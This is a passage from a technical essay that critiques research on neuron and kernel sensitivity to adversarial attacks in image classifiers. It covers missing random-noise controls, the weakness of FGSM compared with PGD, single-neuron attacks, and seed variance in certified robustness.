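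The comparison with 37% is also misleading, because the level expected by chance doesn't depend on the size of each group. The algorithm compares averages, so if the labels had nothing to do with the attack, either group would be equally likely to have the larger average.

Nor do 10,000 images amount to 10,000 independent tests. The same 64 kernels respond to every image, and a kernel that changes a lot on one image tends to change a lot on the next. Suppose the kernels' typical distances vary with a standard deviation of half their mean. If someone assigned 24 fragile labels at random, the gap between the two group averages would have a standard deviation of

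$$0.5\times\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{24}+\tfrac{1}{40}}\approx0.13,$$

or 13% of the mean distance. If the gap then varied from image to image by only 3%, a typical gap of 3.7% would be enough for one group to have the larger average on 89% of images. Random labels would produce a gap at least that large in favor of the "fragile" group almost four times in ten. These numbers are invented, but the real check is easy. An experimenter could shuffle the 64 labels a thousand times, recalculate the share of images each time and see how often it reaches 89%.

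### Would random noise do the same?

A convolution only multiplies and adds, so the change in its output depends on the change in the image and not on the image itself. If $s$ is the pattern of plus and minus signs that FGSM adds, and $k_j$ is the kernel, then

$$k_j*x'-k_j*x=\epsilon\,(k_j*s),\qquad d_j=\epsilon\,\lVert k_j*s\rVert_2,$$

where $*$ stands for the sweep of the kernel over the image. Adding the same pattern to a different photograph would change every first-layer channel by exactly the same amount, even if it fooled nobody there. The distance therefore measures how strongly a kernel responds to a pattern, and not how much harm that response does.

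The formula does not explain the reported trend that stronger attacks targeted the fragile kernels in a larger share of images. FGSM uses the same signs at every strength, so doubling $\epsilon$ doubles every distance and leaves the comparison between the two averages unchanged. The trend may come from clipping, because a pixel at 0.95 can rise by 0.01 but not by 0.34, the step needed to bring MNIST accuracy down to 79.4%. Another possible cause is that the researchers measured the outputs after the ReLU.

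The most obvious alternative explanation for the 89% is that fragile kernels change more under attack because their weights are larger, rather than because the attack targets them. Doubling all of a kernel's weights doubles its distance under any attack. In the AlexNet experiments on single neurons, larger norms also went with larger accuracy drops.

A control with random noise would separate the two explanations. If each pixel moves up or down by $\epsilon$ at random, a kernel's typical change is $\epsilon$ times the square root of its summed squared weights. For the edge kernel with six weights of size 1, this is about $2.4\epsilon$, compared with anything from nothing to $6\epsilon$ under FGSM. The comparison could come out in several ways:

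| Change to the image | Fragile average | Robust average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Random signs, if weight size explains the result | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Random signs, if the attack favors fragile kernels | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

If the ratio under random signs were 2, the attack would disturb the fragile kernels less than expected from their weights. The 2021 paper reports no random-sign control.

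The other remedy is to divide each kernel's change by the size of its clean output, which also cancels the scale of the weights. *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) defines such a ratio and averages it over the neurons of each layer. The ratio can become large after a ReLU, where a clean output can be close to zero. Under an attack of two units on the 0 to 255 scale, the ratio in the twelfth convolutional layer of the paper's VGG-16 was 1.09 before the ReLU and 20.60 after it.

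They also compared attacks with random Gaussian noise. The ratio grew from layer to layer under attack, but under noise it peaked at the third layer, dropped suddenly and then rose again. Early layers therefore respond strongly even to random noise, which makes the missing control especially important for a result about the first layer.

Even if an attack disturbed the fragile kernels clearly more than random noise did, that would not show that it causes errors through them. An experimenter could test this by running the attacked image through the network with the fragile kernels' channels replaced by their outputs on the clean image. If this raised attacked accuracy on CIFAR10 from 59% to 72%, for example, while restoring the same number of robust kernels raised it only to 62%, the result would indicate that the attack causes errors mainly through the fragile kernels.

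### Starting from the attack

Zhang, Liu and colleagues first found the neurons that respond most to an attack and then tested whether the network needs them. They defined a neuron's sensitivity as the average absolute difference between its outputs on clean and attacked images. In a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR10, they multiplied the outputs of the most sensitive 10% of neurons by a factor that they lowered step by step from 1. Accuracy on clean images collapsed at a factor of about 0.7. Doing the same to an equal number of less sensitive neurons, chosen at random three times, had little effect.

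As a group, the neurons that an attack disturbs most are also ones that clean accuracy depends on. This is better evidence for the 2021 idea than the 89% figure, because the experiment had a control group and measured accuracy. But the researchers chose the neurons by their raw change, without dividing by the clean output. A neuron with large outputs tends to change more under attack, and multiplying its output by 0.7 also takes more away from the next layer's input. Choosing the neurons by the normalized ratio would reduce this problem.

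A second comparison has a similar weakness. In the last layer before the class scores, the researchers found an average rank correlation of 0.428 between a neuron's sensitivity and its contribution to the wrong class on attacked images. Both quantities include the neuron's output on the attacked image, so some correlation is likely even if they are otherwise unrelated.

They also aimed attacks at ten target classes and compared the neurons that each attack disturbed most. These were largely the same in the early layers but differed in the later layers. The researchers attribute this to early layers detecting edges and textures that all classes share. Weight size would also produce this overlap in the first layer, since a kernel with large weights responds strongly whatever the attack's target. Either way, we may learn little about a particular attack from which first-layer kernels it disturbs.

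Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, use "sensitivity" for something else, namely the smallest change to a neuron's output that changes the network's answer. For a neuron $i$ that feeds directly into the class scores, it is

$$\Delta_i=\frac{\ell_y-\ell_{\hat y}}{W_{i,\hat y}-W_{i,y}},$$

where $\ell_y$ is the score of the correct class, $\ell_{\hat y}$ the score of a rival, and $W$ holds the neuron's weights into each class. If the correct class leads by 2.0 and the neuron's weight into the rival is 0.5 higher, its output has to rise by 4 to make the two scores equal. A small $\Delta_i$ means a sensitive neuron. No attack enters the definition, so the measure doesn't depend on how an attack happens to move the neuron.

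In Suri and Evans's experiments, removing the most sensitive 20% of these neurons lowered accuracy by 9 points and accuracy under attack by 3 points. Removing nearly half of the neurons, starting with the least sensitive, made almost no difference to either. A group of neurons that strongly influence the network's answer is therefore also fragile in the ablation sense. Suri and Evans had hoped to protect the network with the simplest defense, pruning its sensitive neurons, but no amount of pruning improved robustness while preserving useful accuracy.

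They then built attacks that aim to push a single neuron past its $\Delta_i$. On a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR10, with pixel changes of up to 8 units out of 255, attacking the most sensitive neuron fooled the network on 34.1% of images. Attacking each of the 16 most sensitive neurons separately, and counting an image as fooled if any attempt succeeded, raised this to 99.9%, the same as a strong attack on the whole network. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, attacking one neuron fooled the network on 98.1% of images, with changes of up to 4 units. An attacker can thus choose among many neurons, and a defense that protects only a few may just lead the attacker to target others.

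More recent attacks target specific neurons. *NAT* (2025) trains a separate attack generator for each target neuron. On a single attempt, 37 of the 40 fully trained generators fooled other networks more often than the baseline attacks did. *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* (2025) reports that attacking randomly chosen neurons gives inconsistent results, probably because some neurons have little influence on the network's decisions. Both results show that the choice of neuron matters, but not that FGSM, which targets the final loss, disturbs the influential ones.

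Labels from clean images may miss the neurons that matter under attack deeper in a network. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) lists the most important neurons in each layer of a vision transformer for clean images and for attacked ones. In the first three layers, few neurons appeared only on the attacked list. In the middle layers, such neurons made up 30–40% of that list when the lists covered the top 1% or more, and the share fell again in the last one or two layers. If convolutional networks behave similarly, a match between fragile and attacked neurons in the first layer would not hold in the middle layers.

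### Two repairs

The 2021 researchers also tried to protect the first layer by shrinking the robust kernels and enlarging the fragile ones. They stacked the weights of the robust kernels into a matrix $K$, one kernel per row, and split it with a singular value decomposition:

$$K=U\Sigma V^{\top}.$$

This writes the kernels as mixtures of a few basic patterns, and each singular value in $\Sigma$ gives the strength of one pattern. The researchers then reduced the singular values, using a threshold $\tau$ from work on removing noise from matrices, and multiplied the result back together to get a compressed matrix $\tilde K$. Finally they multiplied every fragile kernel by

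$$\alpha=1+\lVert K-\tilde K\rVert_2,$$

so that the fragile kernels grow more when the robust ones lose more.

The paper describes the compression in two incompatible ways. It says that only the most important features are retained, which would mean deleting patterns weaker than $\tau$. But it also says that the singular values are clamped to at most $\tau$, which weakens the strongest patterns and leaves the faint ones unchanged. With singular values of 5, 2 and 0.3 and $\tau = 1$, the first method gives 5, 2 and 0, and the second gives 1, 1 and 0.3. If the norm in the formula is the largest singular value of the difference, $\alpha$ is 1.3 with the first method and 5 with the second. Anyone repeating the repair would have to guess which method the researchers used.

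The researchers expected that changing the amplified kernels would take a larger attack. But multiplying a kernel's weights by 1.3 also multiplies the change in its output by 1.3, so a smaller attack is enough to produce the same change in the outputs that the algorithm compares. Compression also reduces the total squared change of the robust kernels. On the same pair of images, the repair should therefore make the fragile average larger relative to the robust one. Yet the researchers report that, in an MNIST network trained for 10 epochs, attacks targeted the fragile kernels on a smaller share of images after the repair. The most likely reason is that they recomputed the attack for the repaired network, whose gradients point in other directions.

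However, a smaller share isn't a gain in accuracy. The conclusion claims better robustness for a network with little training, but the text doesn't give the repaired network's accuracy on attacked images.

In their 2023 repair method, Pravin and colleagues label each layer by its difference score, freeze the fragile layers and continue training the robust and antifragile ones on clean images. Their formula and text are inconsistent about the sign of that score, so it is unclear which layers they froze. In their plots for ResNet-18, the selectively trained networks kept more accuracy under attack than regularly trained ones on MNIST, CIFAR10 and Tiny ImageNet. The improvement was smallest on MNIST, which they attribute to the simplicity of the digits.

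These results at least measure accuracy under attack. The abstract claims improvements for ResNet and ShuffleNet models, and the conclusion claims them for every architecture tested, including SqueezeNet, but the plots cover only ResNet-18. The paper also doesn't compare its method with freezing the same number of layers at random. Freezing any layers limits how much a network can keep adjusting to its training images. That alone might change its accuracy under attack, so the gain can't be credited to the labels without this comparison.

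### Why FGSM is too weak a test

Both repairs were tested only against FGSM, which takes a single step in a direction computed at the original image. If the loss does not change linearly, that direction may be wrong for a full-size step. For example, an attack might be allowed to move a pixel at 0.50 by up to 0.10. If the loss gradient there is positive, FGSM moves the pixel to 0.60. But if the loss peaks at 0.53 and is lower at 0.60 than at 0.50, this step makes the image easier to classify, even if a smaller step within the limit would have fooled the network.

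Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\!\left(x_t+a\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(x_t,y,\theta)\right)\right).$$

Here $a$ is the size of a small step, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ takes any pixel that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value and brings it back within that limit. With steps of 0.03, PGD would reach the peak at 0.53. Iterative attacks like PGD remain a standard way to measure robustness, as in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026).

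In the 2021 study, FGSM with a step of 0.01, about 2.5 units out of 255, lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR10 from 75.87% to 58.88%. In Zhang, Liu and colleagues' experiments, PGD with a limit of 2 units lowered a VGG-16's accuracy from 91.1% to 20.6%, and a limit of 8 units lowered it to 0.1%. Part of the difference may come from the networks rather than the attacks, but a defense that looks adequate against the FGSM attack could easily fail against PGD. A VGG-16 trained on attacked images kept 37.2% accuracy at 8 units, and its neurons also changed less under attack.

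A repair can defeat FGSM without making the network safer. If larger weights push the probability of the correct class so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, the sign function returns zero and FGSM leaves the image unchanged. An attack that uses the class scores directly, or takes gradients from a similar network, would still work. The 2021 paper notes that attackers can get around defenses that hide gradients, and its own repair enlarges weights, so it should have ruled out this explanation.

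Even PGD can miss successful attacks, as the results of Suri and Evans show. They trained a network with a penalty that discourages reliance on any single neuron. It kept 92.9% accuracy on clean CIFAR10 images, and PGD with 100 iterations and 20 restarts fooled it on 49.5% of images, compared with 99.9% for ordinary training. They conclude that it resists PGD slightly better than a network trained on attacked images, which PGD fooled on 50.7%. But their own attack on the top 16 neurons fooled the penalized network on 66.9% of images under the same pixel limit, so PGD had missed many successful attacks. The 16-neuron attack fooled the network trained on attacked images on only 47.9%. When each network is judged by the stronger of the two attacks against it, the penalized network is the less resistant one.

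### How much a new seed can change

Any attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, because a better attack may exist. A verifier gives a lower bound by trying to prove that no change within a given size can alter the network's answer on an image. The share of images with such a proof is the network's certified robustness. The true share of images that no attack within that size can flip lies between the certified share and the share that the best attack tried fails to flip.

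Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small ResNets on MNIST that differed only in their random seeds. They stopped training each network when it reached 99.4% test accuracy, then ran the verifier on the same 100 test images for each. For pixel changes of up to 0.007, the verifier certified 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between networks. Test accuracy varied by only 0.057 points. These results are for whole networks, but they are relevant to repairs of some neurons or layers because people who make such repairs are also making a claim about the whole network.

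If a repaired network's robustness varied this much, a comparison of three repaired with three ordinary runs would say very little. The standard error of the difference between the two averages would be

$$28.9\times\sqrt{\tfrac13+\tfrac13}\approx23.6\text{ points}.$$

A real gain of 10 points would be indistinguishable from noise, and a repair that did nothing could easily appear to gain 20. For a 10-point gain to reach two standard errors, each group would need about 67 runs. Repairing the same networks that serve as the comparison should help, because a lucky seed then benefits both versions, but the experimenter has to report the gain for each pair. The shaded bands in the plots of Pravin and colleagues appear to show the spread over networks saved at different epochs, not how much the gain varies between seeds.

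The 28.9-point spread is probably close to a worst case. Le and Cao found the largest spread at the limit where about half the images had a proof, with smaller spreads on either side. Their verifier also timed out after five minutes per image, so some of the variation may reflect how hard a network is to verify rather than how easily an attack can fool it.

The same experiment on photographs of the surface of Mars, in which a network has to detect frost, gave a standard deviation of 5 to 6 points for most attack limits. Chance alone would produce about that much spread if every image independently had the average chance of a proof, so the seeds may hardly have differed. At the largest limit, the standard deviation reached 11.8 points, clearly more than chance would produce.

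Le and Cao also surveyed eleven papers that report better certified robustness. The largest gain in each paper ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, and none gave a confidence interval. A gain smaller than the standard deviation between seeds can still be real if it is averaged over enough runs, but a reader can't judge that without knowing how much the runs varied.

Picking the best seed doesn't solve the problem either. Le and Cao split their 100 images into two halves and measured how closely the networks' robustness on one half correlated with their robustness on the other. The correlation was at least 0.966 for MNIST but fell as low as 0.311 for the Mars photographs, where a network that looked robust on the first 50 images was often unremarkable on the other 50.
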